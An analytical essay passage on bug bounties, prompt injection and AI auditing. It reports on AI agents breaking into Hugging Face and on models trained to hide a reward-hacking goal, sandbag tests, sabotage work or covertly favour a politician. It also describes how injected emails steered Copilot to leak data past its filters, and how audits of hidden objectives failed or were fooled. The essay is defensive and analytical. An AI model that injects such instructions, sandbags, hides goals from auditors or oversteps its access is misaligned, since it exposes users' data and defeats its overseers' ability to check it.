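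These were bug reports of every kind, mostly outside any bounty, and the study measured whether they were valid, not how deep their causes were. It is good evidence that careful use of AI produces real findings, but it doesn't show whether AI mainly finds more missing checks or also finds bad business rules.

### How programmes have responded

Some companies have tried to move hunters towards harder problems. In April 2026, Google refocused its Android and Chrome bounties on the greatest risks to users and on faults that are hard for automated AI tools to detect. In May, GitHub began giving merchandise instead of money for low-risk findings. Both changes make submitting large numbers of easy bugs less profitable.

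The same companies now ask for shorter, more easily checked reports. Google prefers a report with little more than a reproducer, and GitHub requires a working demonstration. Daniel Andrew of the security company Intruder told IT Brew that this could exclude some kinds of vulnerability, but typically the less important ones. That is doubtful for design flaws. A hunter can easily demonstrate five refunds on one order, but no short program can demonstrate that the shop fails to review small refunds (d). She would have to explain why the review rule is inadequate, and an AI tool can imitate that kind of explanation.

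Platforms have added hurdles of their own, several of which Oyama and colleagues list. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and returns it if the report was wrong but made in good faith. Immunefi allows newcomers one report a day until they earn a reward. HackerOne now checks researchers' identities, and its bounty for the software platform Node.js blocks researchers with no track record. The developers of Firedancer, a program for running the Solana blockchain, went further in October 2026. Hunters must permanently destroy one SOL, Solana's currency, for each report they want considered, even if it turns out to be a duplicate.

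A fee per report is a much smaller burden for someone who sends one report after 120 hours of work than for someone who sends fifteen in the same time. Of these hurdles, rules about track records could do more damage to deep work, because they could exclude people with relevant expertise. An accountant might be the first person to notice that the shop's refund limits don't make sense, but she may never have reported a bug before.

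Automatic triage has a similar weakness, because a report of a business logic flaw can easily look like a complaint about normal behaviour, and the system may close it before a person reads it. HackenProof said in October that AI handled 70% of its submissions without human help, and it aimed for 85% by the end of the year. HackerOne uses AI agents to close clear cases such as spam and duplicates. These systems can give staff more time for difficult reports, but only if they leave those reports open.

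### Deeper reports or just more of them?

Cheap AI bug-finding could lead bounties to turn up deeper flaws by making easy bugs less valuable. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that the company is seeing more rediscoveries. Most bounties pay only the first reporter, so hunters who rely on the same tools will increasingly lose payouts to each other. Companies can also run these tools before outsiders do. Skilled hunters would then have good reason to look for faults that take knowledge of a business to find.

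The difference in pay may be too large for this to happen by itself. In the earlier invented example, a narrow bug paid $30 an hour and a design flaw about $4. If AI cut the search for a narrow bug from eight hours to one, while duplicates cut the chance of payment from 0.4 to 0.04, the narrow bug would still pay $24 an hour. AI would also have to make design flaws much quicker to find, or companies would have to cut rewards for easy bugs, as GitHub has done for low-risk ones.

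The pessimistic reading is that the people who could recognise a design flaw spend their time rejecting bad reports or fixing a constant supply of real but narrow bugs. Shubham Shah of Searchlight Cyber told IT Brew that junk reports already draw attention away from serious ones, and that skilled hunters may lose motivation if programmes respond badly. Better AI models don't remove this problem. Curl's maintainers now spend hours a day on good reports, which is time they can't spend rethinking a design.

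The pessimistic reading better fits what small open-source projects did in early 2026, when they closed or paused bounties instead of redesigning them. Large companies can afford to change their prices and hire more triage staff, so they have a better chance of getting deeper reports. Judging whether Google and GitHub are getting them requires knowing what they have repaired since the spring, because rising submission counts don't show how deep the reports are. Even if the reports are deeper, the resulting repairs would take time to appear. Anthropic is cutting its standard deadline for publishing serious vulnerabilities from 90 days to 30, but it will still negotiate a longer schedule when a fix requires changing a specification.

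## What happens when the flaw is in the design: prompt injection

Prompt injection is a useful test of whether valid reports lead to design fixes, because outsiders keep reporting it and it stems from how language models read text. Between June 2025 and June 2026, researchers disclosed three prompt injection attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Microsoft blocked each one, but the underlying weakness remains. Researchers have also built systems whose design limits the damage, but these complete fewer tasks.

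### Instructions and data in one stream

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published an analysis by David C of what causes prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares the problem with SQL injection, an attack from the 1990s in which text that a visitor enters on a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

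A language model receives the developer's instructions and any outside text as one sequence, with no separate channel for data, and predicts what comes next. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him. The recruiter meant the whole CV as data, but the model has no reliable way to distinguish data from instructions.

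Developers can train a model to prioritize the developer's instructions, mark outside text as data, or screen that text with a detector. These measures make attacks fail more often but don't rule them out. If a detector stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. David C is especially wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

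David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special permissions on the outsider's behalf. Developers can usually fix an ordinary one, but with a language model, he thinks they should assume that some tricks will work and use ordinary code to limit the damage. He cites a rule that a model reading somebody's text should have no more power than that person. Under this rule, the shop's refund agent couldn't approve a refund while reading a customer's email, so the shop would have to move that decision elsewhere. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

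David C says it's "very possible" that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI compared the problem with online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. These are expert judgements about current technology, and someone may still invent a model that keeps instructions and data apart. But prompt injection is a design flaw in current models, because a model that follows a stranger's instructions is still working as its developers built it.

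### Three leaks from Copilot

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct from public reports. In January 2025, the company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. The attacker only had to email an employee, who could then trigger the leak without clicking on anything, just by using Copilot for normal work. The attack got past a detector for injected instructions, a filter on links and a browser restriction on outside websites.

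Microsoft began repairs in the spring, completed them on its own servers in May, and published an advisory in June. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* reports that the full repair took five months. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, reproduces an assessment in which CISA recorded no exploitation.

Microsoft called the vulnerability "fully mitigated" in its advisory, which is reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Aim's researchers told Fortune (2025) that it came from a fundamental design flaw in AI agents. Both can be right, because a company can mitigate one vulnerability without removing the design flaw that caused it. Microsoft also told Fortune that it was adding more layers of defence.

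Reddy and Gujral describe two of the changes. Microsoft began removing certain links and images from outside content, which closes particular attack routes. It also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. The second change is closer to a redesign because it limits what Copilot can do regardless of the instructions in an email, though it may also make Copilot less useful.

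Aim had already presented the problem as a class of vulnerabilities. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says Aim disclosed several attack chains to Microsoft and warned that the same technique might work on other chatbots and agents. In a blog post about Ravia's report, Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes these attacks to products that combine access to private data, exposure to text that may be malicious and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but an email assistant needs the first two to be useful.

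Two more Copilot attacks followed, both from the security company Varonis. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes them:

| Attack | Reporter | Victim's part | Data at risk | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Security, January 2025 | Ordinary use of Copilot | Internal files and messages | May 2025 |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Varonis, August 2025 | One click | The user's data | January 2026 |
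| SearchLeak, Copilot Enterprise Search | Varonis | One click | Emails, calendar entries and indexed files | By June 2026 |

EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak show that Microsoft's earlier repairs didn't protect related products from the same type of attack. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, an outsider's text steered the assistant, and the browser restriction then failed to stop the data from leaving. The Next Web goes a little too far in concluding that each attack bypassed protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. SearchLeak used the same one-click technique as Reprompt, but against a different Copilot product, and EchoLeak began with an email instead of a link, so the three attacks don't show that the earlier repairs stopped working.

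SearchLeak also depended on two familiar kinds of web fault, which engineers know how to repair. Fixing either could stop the attack without making the model any better at telling instructions from data. This is a sensible quick repair, but an attacker who finds another way to get data out can exploit the same weakness in the model.

Microsoft's records make this pattern hard to see. Its advisory for SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), has the same title as its advisory for EchoLeak, and both describe the flaw as "fully mitigated". Microsoft used the same title and wording for another Copilot flaw in 2026. The SearchLeak advisory classes the cause as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in a command. That category suits SQL injection, where certain characters have a special meaning in database commands. If David C is right, a prompt injection doesn't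 need special characters, because any ordinary sentence can act as an instruction.

The severity scores are also inconsistent. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft had judged that the attack could reach beyond the faulty component and alter some data, and the database's scorers disagreed with both judgments. A year later, Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5. The extra click accounts for one point of the difference from EchoLeak. The other 1.8 points come from Microsoft judging that SearchLeak could neither reach beyond the faulty component nor alter data. A bounty that bases its payouts on CVSS scores could therefore pay quite different amounts for similar design flaws.

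These cases support the defenders of bounties on finding design flaws and the critics on fixing them. Outsiders recognised a design flaw without seeing Microsoft's code, and Aim explained how it might affect other products. Microsoft treated all three reports as vulnerabilities and acted on them, but its published advisories give no sign that it removed the common cause.

### "Expected" behaviour in the Model Context Protocol

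A vendor may also decline to fix a reported design flaw. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic created in late 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. According to Tom's Hardware, the security company OX Security found that MCP's official development kits can pass a user's input directly into system commands, so an attacker who controls the input could run their own commands. OX described four families of exploits. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected".

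This problem is mainly about running commands and needn't involve prompt injection, but it raises the same design question. The kits include a feature that starts programs on the user's computer, so starting one isn't a malfunction. Anthropic could reasonably argue that each product's developer knows which programs the product needs and should block the rest. We can't tell whether this was its reasoning from one quoted word of a private exchange.

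The argument for changing the protocol is that developers who build on these kits inherit the exposure by default. Safer kits would give some protection even to developers who forgot to add a check. Fixing individual products doesn't change the default, so the next product can start with the same exposure.

Calling a behaviour "expected" means that the software follows its specification. That is a good reason to reject a report of an implementation bug, but not a report of a design flaw, where the specification itself is in dispute. For example, a bounty that excludes expected behaviour could reject a report about Microsoft's old image format, which ran code as its designers intended.

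### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

David C recommends controls that constrain an agent's actions with ordinary code. He names a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. Their system, CaMeL, builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that can use tools and another that reads untrusted text. If the refund agent used CaMeL, it would work roughly like this:

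1. The shop gives a trusted instruction, such as "find the order in this email and refund the customer if the rules allow it".
2. A privileged model turns this instruction into a short program that lists every step. It never sees the email.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and fills in the details the program needs, such as the order number and the amount. It can't use any tools.
4. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may receive it.
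5. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against rules written in code. The shop might allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and only up to the order's price. If an action breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks a person for approval.

A customer could still write an email telling the agent to send him the shop's customer list. The quarantined model might try to obey, but it has no way to send anything, and the program contains no step for sending a list. The email can change details in the program but can't add new steps.

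Labels are necessary because an attacker can cause harm by changing only a detail. If the program sends a document to an address that the quarantined model found in an email, the attacker might supply his own address without changing any of the program's steps. The interpreter can block this if its rules forbid sending the document to outsiders.

CaMeL would greatly reduce the harm from the steerable agent (b), but it wouldn't fix the refund limit (c). If the shop's rule still allowed $200 per message, the interpreter would approve five refunds in five messages, so somebody would have to notice that the rule was wrong. CaMeL also can't guarantee that an answer is true. An email could get the quarantined model to write a misleading summary, which the program would then pass on to an employee.

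Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks that includes email, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, up from 67% in the first version of the paper a few months earlier. An unprotected system completed 84%. CaMeL also processed almost three times as much text as the unprotected system, which makes each task more expensive.

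These figures leave out the work of writing and maintaining the rules. If the rules are too loose, the guarantees cover very little, but rules that are too strict make the agent ask for approval so often that people may start approving requests without reading them. CaMeL might have stopped EchoLeak, but only if its designers had treated every way an answer can send data out as an action to check, and Microsoft's engineers had missed at least one of those ways.

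The loss of performance also depends on the task. An agent that operates a computer through its screen often has to look at a page before it can decide what to do next, so its actions are hard to plan in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues adapted the idea to such agents by having a model plan several branches before the agent sees any untrusted content. Their design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. They also found that an attacker could manipulate what appears on the screen to steer the agent into the wrong branch of an approved plan.

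To a company that receives a report like EchoLeak, a patch usually looks better than a redesign. A patch closes a known attack route within months and affects customers little, while a redesign makes the whole product somewhat less capable. A redesign becomes more attractive if the company expects many more reports of the same kind, or if a single successful attack could be very damaging.

### Google's "inherent" abuse risks

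Google's abuse rules describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features," but Google also gives an example in which the design flaw can be fixed. A social network lets people import their contacts to see which friends already use it. A spammer could use the same feature to look up huge numbers of people and build a database of targets. Google's remedy is to keep the feature and add a quota on lookups, because the missing quota is a business logic flaw.

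Google accepts reports of such flaws, provided they show "a design or implementation issue" that could lead to significant harm. When it expanded the programme to cover abuse, Google (2018) said that valid reports tended to result in changes to a product's code. *Announcing new reward amounts for abuse risk researchers* (Henson and Hupa, 2020) reported more than 750 previously unknown abuse risks over the next two years. We don't know how many of these led to a new business rule, but the figures suggest that Google doesn't dismiss inherent risks. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* says its experts also look for such risks in design reviews before a product launches.

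The reasoning applies less well to prompt injection. An email assistant has to read strangers' emails, so some exposure is unavoidable. Google usually responds to abuse by preventing exploitation "at scale". That works against a spammer who needs thousands of lookups, but in EchoLeak a single email could have been enough, so a quota would have helped very little. Strictly limiting where Copilot could send data would have helped a lot, and summarising email doesn't require the ability to send confidential data to outsiders.

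Google also has a rule against paying for issues it already knows about, which probably does more to keep reports narrow. Every large AI developer knows that models confuse instructions with data, so a researcher will probably earn nothing for explaining this general flaw but may earn thousands of dollars for finding a new way to exploit it. The rule is reasonable, but it means the bounty mostly pays for new examples of prompt injection, and Google has to decide for itself when there are enough of them to justify a redesign.

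Google also warns that abuse reports can take longer to assess than others, because its staff have to review the existing defences and work out how a real attacker would behave and why.

### A flaw that many companies share

A bounty normally covers one company's products, but prompt injection can affect any product in which a model reads outside text. Responsibility for MCP is even harder to assign. Anthropic created the standard and donated it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, and OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it. Each of these companies could pay a bounty for a fault that MCP causes in its own product, and then fix only that product.

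A company has little reason to pay for a repair that mostly benefits others. Suppose a safer design would cost $1 million and save each of ten companies $200,000 (invented figures). Together they would save $2 million, but none would fund it alone. Their bounties have the same problem, because each company sets its rewards by the harm to its own products and users.

Researchers who found flaws affecting several developers asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them. The answer was often several places, each with its own form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while MITRE's ATLAS form had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports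 with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

FLARE-AI is meant to connect these separate systems through a single form, without replacing them. Its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about it between June and August 2025, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two bounty platforms. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system directs reports of such material to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept them itself, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

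For other reports, the form then shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected systems, and the reporter chooses among them. It then sends the same report, in a format that other software can process, to AI developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC and incident databases. By default it keeps no copy. Reporters who prefer to contact companies themselves can download the report.

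This should save a lot of duplicate work and could make shared flaws easier to recognise. If ten companies receive the same report, they have less reason to treat the problem as a quirk of their own products, and an incident database can connect it with similar cases. But FLARE-AI doesn't change what any company pays for. Their triage teams could all still close the report as a known issue or expected behaviour. A reporter might also break one programme's secrecy rules by telling the other nine companies.

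Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which Longpre and colleagues corrected. The team hasn't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also acknowledges that collecting information about unfixed flaws in one place could attract attackers.

When a fault in ordinary software affects several companies, CERT/CC already coordinates the repairs, usually by helping the companies agree on when to disclose the fault. Prompt injection has no single patch for them to install, so they would also have to agree on what an agent may do after it has read text from an untrusted source.

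## How much access testers need to find deep flaws

Bounties might find mostly shallow faults because of what companies pay for, or because of what hunters can see. Google's 2024 reward increase gave some evidence about pay. The best evidence about access comes from auditing games, in which one team builds a fault into a model and another tries to find it with a fixed set of tools. Searching the model's training data has helped in the experiments that allowed it, while tools for reading the model's internal activity have sometimes helped and sometimes misled testers. But these games hide faults inside the model, whereas the refund agent's limit per message (c) and rule about staff review (d) are outside it.

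### A ladder of access

Between black-box and white-box access, writers often place a "grey-box" level, but they disagree about what it contains. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use the term for a limited view inside the model, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means the logs, system prompts and records of tool use that a company has when it deploys somebody else's model. (A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a developer gives a model.) A tester could have either kind of grey-box access without the other, so it's clearer to list what she can actually see:

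| Access | What it could reveal about the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Public interface | The leaking order page (a), the steerable agent (b) and the five refunds (c) |
| Interface with safeguards switched off | Whether the model itself resists a steering email or depends on a filter |
| System prompt and tool permissions | The agent's refund instructions and the limits on its refund tool |
| Source code | How the software counts refunds towards the $200 limit |
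| Weights and training data | Whether training taught the model to approve doubtful claims |
| Logs and staff | The rule that staff review only refunds above $200 (d), and whether customers already exploit it |

A tester can have a high level of access without the lower ones. If the shop rents its model from an AI company, it can't show anyone the weights, but it could show a tester its staff instructions right away.

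OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, and the outside inquiry into them also had an odd mixture of access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, looking into seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, though even an ordinary bounty hunter can query a public product. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

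Companies sometimes share documents instead. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. This let METR criticise the company's reasoning, including the parts that Anthropic withheld from the public. This kind of access is still unusual. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that third parties can often only query a model through its API, the interface that other software uses, and that their access depends on the developer's discretion.

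### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor who can only query a system can't examine it rigorously. Their first reason is that there are too many possible inputs to test. Tests can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. An auditor who tries 10,000 random conversations has a 90% chance of missing it, yet a service with a million conversations a day would produce it about ten times daily.

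A black-box auditor can't test the parts of a system separately, so she may not know whether the model or a filter blocked her request. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without removing the underlying fault.

White-box access helps with some of this. Auditors can use the model's own calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, which is often much more efficient than guessing. They can also retrain a copy to see whether a dangerous ability is still there. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect replies and look for flattery. If a white-box auditor finds nothing in the model's internal activity that distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, she has stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt to users' politics.

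"Outside-the-box" access, as the paper calls it, matters most for finding design flaws. It covers source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. An auditor can use these to learn where the developer took a shortcut, or why it chose one design over another. An auditor who learns that the shop tested its agent only on single emails would know to try several.

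The argument rests mainly on a survey of techniques, so it doesn't show how many more faults an auditor would find at each level of access. Later work includes some examples. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), a test of models' internals often found substantial bias where a standard black-box test found little. The researchers then confirmed the bias with a different black-box test, so it was detectable from outside with the right test.

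*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) places more emphasis on black-box access, calling it the minimum for any audit. Querying a system shows how it behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than giving testers access to its internals. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, and it's a useful warning against studying only the weights, since the refund agent's model could be harmless by itself and still lose the shop money through the tools around it.

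### The search for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking as a goal, then trained it to conceal that goal. Four teams looked for the goal without knowing what it was, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access failed.

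People often cite this result in favour of deeper access, but the experiment was small. Even if access had made no difference, there would have been a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail was the API team. The teams also differed in access to both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

AI agents have since replayed the game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something a person can read. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to stick with their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic says both the interpretability tools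 and searching the training data were key to winning.

The two levels of access can work together. In one of the agent's successes, interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent used this to decide what to ask in a black-box chat, which confirmed the behaviour. Anthropic used this game while developing the agent, so the 13% and 42% figures may be too high for a new model.

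### When more access didn't help

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a harder game with partners, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They gave a small team the weights of five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on some tests. After 160 person-hours, the testers had judged only one model correctly, when random guessing would have got two or three right on average. They caught one sandbagger but also suspected all three harmless models, and they named the sandbagger they had missed as the only model fit for deployment.

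The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer sharply raised the scores of the sandbagger they had missed, and they identified it. But they became less sure about the one they had caught earlier, and finished with two correct judgments out of five. Later analysis suggested the same training would have exposed the other sandbagger too, if they had found time to try it on the right test.

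During the first phase, a detector that reads internal activity had correctly flagged the missed sandbagger. The testers didn't trust it, partly because it also reacted to harmless quirks that the other team had added to confuse them. Reading transcripts also misled them. The scoring rules may have made the result look worse because they rewarded extreme confidence. Still, having the weights helped the testers little because they couldn't tell true alarms from false ones. The rules also barred them from learning how the other team had trained the models, which a real auditor could ask about.

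AuditBench compares tools on a larger scale. Researchers trained 14 hidden behaviours into its 56 models and concealed them in four ways. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, which all used a second model to write many varied inputs, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

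All three are black-box tools, and they beat every white-box tool (one that reads or changes a model's internals). On the easier models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, the white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. One tool, meant to make models more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

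I think white-box access could still be useful despite this result. The agent used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often ignored good tools or misread their results. A skilled person might do better. The most effective "black-box" tools also needed more control over the model's input than a normal chat window gives, so a bounty hunter with only the public product couldn't have used them all. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged by accident.

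Knowing what to look for can matter more than having any of these tools. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models that covertly favoured one politician in rare circumstances. Five fixed black-box techniques never detected this, even when the tester knew the circumstances. When the tester knew which politician the model favoured, some techniques worked, but none succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model.

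The fault was much easier to find in the training data. An AI monitor that rated random samples of 100 conversations picked out some of the harmful ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it was less precise at that level. A sample of that size has a 4% chance of containing no harmful conversations. An auditor can check for this kind of fault with a modest sample if the company hands over the real data.

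Black-box testing works much better when a model doesn't hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher at Anthropic had to pick out from five candidates the three models trained to sabotage the company's work. He read reports and transcripts from about 2,100 automated tests per model and judged all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone flagged only one saboteur, because its averages and summaries obscured clear evidence in individual transcripts.

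He did not need the weights, but he had inside knowledge. He does this job in Anthropic's real audits, and the models mainly sabotaged work that resembled Anthropic's own. Treutlein and colleagues note that the sabotaging models would be hard to distinguish from harmless ones without that kind of material. An outsider with the same black-box access might not have known which tasks to set.

Other resources can also partly substitute for access. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to perform three audits, varying how much of the target model each network could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger network mattered more than access for measuring whether a classifier treated two groups equally. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced a model's real answer. When the task was detecting lies by language models,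 access one step inside the model helped a lot, and further steps added little. More access sometimes made the detector worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

A company that won't show its model's internals might therefore offer more free queries instead, at least for some questions. However, these networks learned from examples with known answers, and an auditor looking for an unknown design flaw has no such examples.

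### Secrecy, theft and smaller crowds

Companies object to deeper access mainly because it could expose trade secrets, personal data or the model's weights. Anyone who stole a powerful model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards.

Casper and colleagues suggest three protections. Auditors could run their tools on the developer's servers through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or they could work at the developer's offices. Contracts and law could also bind them to secrecy, as in financial auditing. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, which are similarly sensitive. Casper and colleagues concede that building an interface that is both secure and flexible is an unsolved problem, and that companies may find it harder to enforce rules on auditors than on their own staff.

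Black-box access carries these risks too. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary APIs to extract training data and imitate leading models. I think the danger of theft is a good reason to limit who can see a powerful model's weights, but it has very little bearing on whether a shop should show a tester its refund policy.

The shop has a different reason for secrecy. If it published the rule that staff review only refunds above $200, fraudsters would know to keep their claims at or below that amount. To share the rule without publishing it, the shop would have to choose a few testers and have them sign an agreement, which gives up the variety of an open crowd. That may still be worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, a crowd of 200 independent outsiders had an 87% chance of finding a flaw. Twenty chosen testers would do as well if seeing the rules raised each one's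 chance from 1% to 10%.

Defenders of bounties can fairly object that outsiders have found deep flaws without such access. Aim Security, for example, recognised the design flaw behind EchoLeak, but that attack sent confidential data out of the company, which was obviously wrong. Access matters more when a tester can't recognise a flaw without knowing the rule the system is meant to follow, as in the smart-contract contests, where contestants could read the source code.

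### A planted objective is not a business logic flaw

None of the auditing games above tested whether access helps people find bad business rules. A planted objective is a tendency that researchers trained into a model's weights, often along with a tendency to hide it. Business logic flaws are in the process, so the refund agent would still have its $200 limit per message even if the shop replaced the model with a perfectly honest one. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, says it's unclear how well success in these games transfers even to real models with real hidden goals, which are closer to what the games tested than business rules are.

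An outsider may find a refund limit more easily than a planted objective, because nobody has tried to hide the limit. But a planted objective has a known right answer, while the shop's managers might disagree about whether their limit is a fault at all. Interpretability tools wouldn't help testers find the rule about staff review, since the model may contain no trace of it. Because of these differences, the success rates from these games can't be used to estimate what share of business logic flaws a bounty misses.

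The value of knowing how people built a system and meant it to work probably does carry over from planted objectives to business rules. Training data provides that information for a planted objective, and written policies, logs and interviews would provide it for a business rule. This argument rests on the definitions, but an experiment could test it fairly cheaply. Researchers could build several copies of a refund service, plant faults in the business rules and assign testers at random to three groups. The first would get only the public interface, the second would also get the system prompt and policies, and the third would get all of that plus logs and staff interviews. Paying half of each group by the hour and half per accepted report would separate the effect of access from that of pay.

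Until someone does this, the earlier invented figures at least show why both could matter. Looking for a design flaw paid about $4 an hour there, against $30 for narrow bugs. Suppose access to the shop's policies raised the researcher's chance of finding a flaw from 0.5 to 0.9 and cut the search from 120 hours to 40:

| Change | Expected pay per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $4 |
| The company accepts every such report | $10 |
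| She sees the policies | $23 |
| Both | $56 |

In this example, the design flaw is worth her time only if both changes are made. How much each change matters depends on the fault. Better pay alone could be enough for the five refunds (c), which an outsider can already discover by trying them. No reward would make up for being unable to see the rule about staff review (d).

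## What an audit would have to cover

An auditor with guaranteed access has a good chance of finding the shop's rule that staff review only refunds above $200 (d), which a bounty hunter can't see. But this depends on the audit's scope. If the shop commissions an audit of its language model alone, even an excellent auditor might never read the staff instructions.

### Parts that pass and a system that fails

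The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's work on language models is a useful starting point for an audit with a wider scope. In 2020 the institute listed 78 risks of machine learning in general, and its *BIML Results* (2024) describes how it adapted that list to language models. According to the abstract quoted in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), the new analysis organises risks by component and adds risks of the system as a whole. It is meant to help engineers secure their own applications. An auditor would have to narrow the list again, from language models to this refund agent, because no general list can include the fact that one shop counts its refund limit per message (c).

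The whole-system step matters most for design flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a company's overall risk by examining only part of it. An auditor of the refund agent could make this mistake in several ways. She might test only the public agent while the shop's phone staff use another version with a higher limit. The shop might give the agent a new tool the day after she finishes. Or she might check the public website thoroughly and ignore a poorly protected internal database.

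She could also test each part separately and miss how the parts work together. The model might refuse all obvious fraud, the refund tool might enforce the $200 limit exactly as written, and staff might review every refund above $200. All three would pass, but a customer could still collect $1,000 on a $250 order.

Published outside reviews of AI companies offer little help with business rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at its lowest level of assurance, and mentions an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss. Both reviews concern the dangers of powerful models. The paper found that, as of December 2025, most outside assessments looked at what models can do and how they tend to behave, and far fewer looked at the controls around a model or how the company makes decisions.

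### Eight parts of the scope

An audit meant to find design and business logic flaws would need to cover at least the following:

| Part | Main question | Evidence to demand | Access needed | Faults it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and abuse cases | Who could gain by misusing the product? | Specifications, past fraud, complaints | Documents and product managers | Designs that assume honest users |
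| Data flows and trust boundaries | Whose data comes in, and where can it go? | A map of data flows, compared with real traffic | Source code and logs | Leaks between customers, routes for prompt injection |
| Tool permissions | What could an attacker do with full control of the model? | Permission settings and the code of each tool | Configuration and a test copy | Excessive authority, checks that only the model makes |
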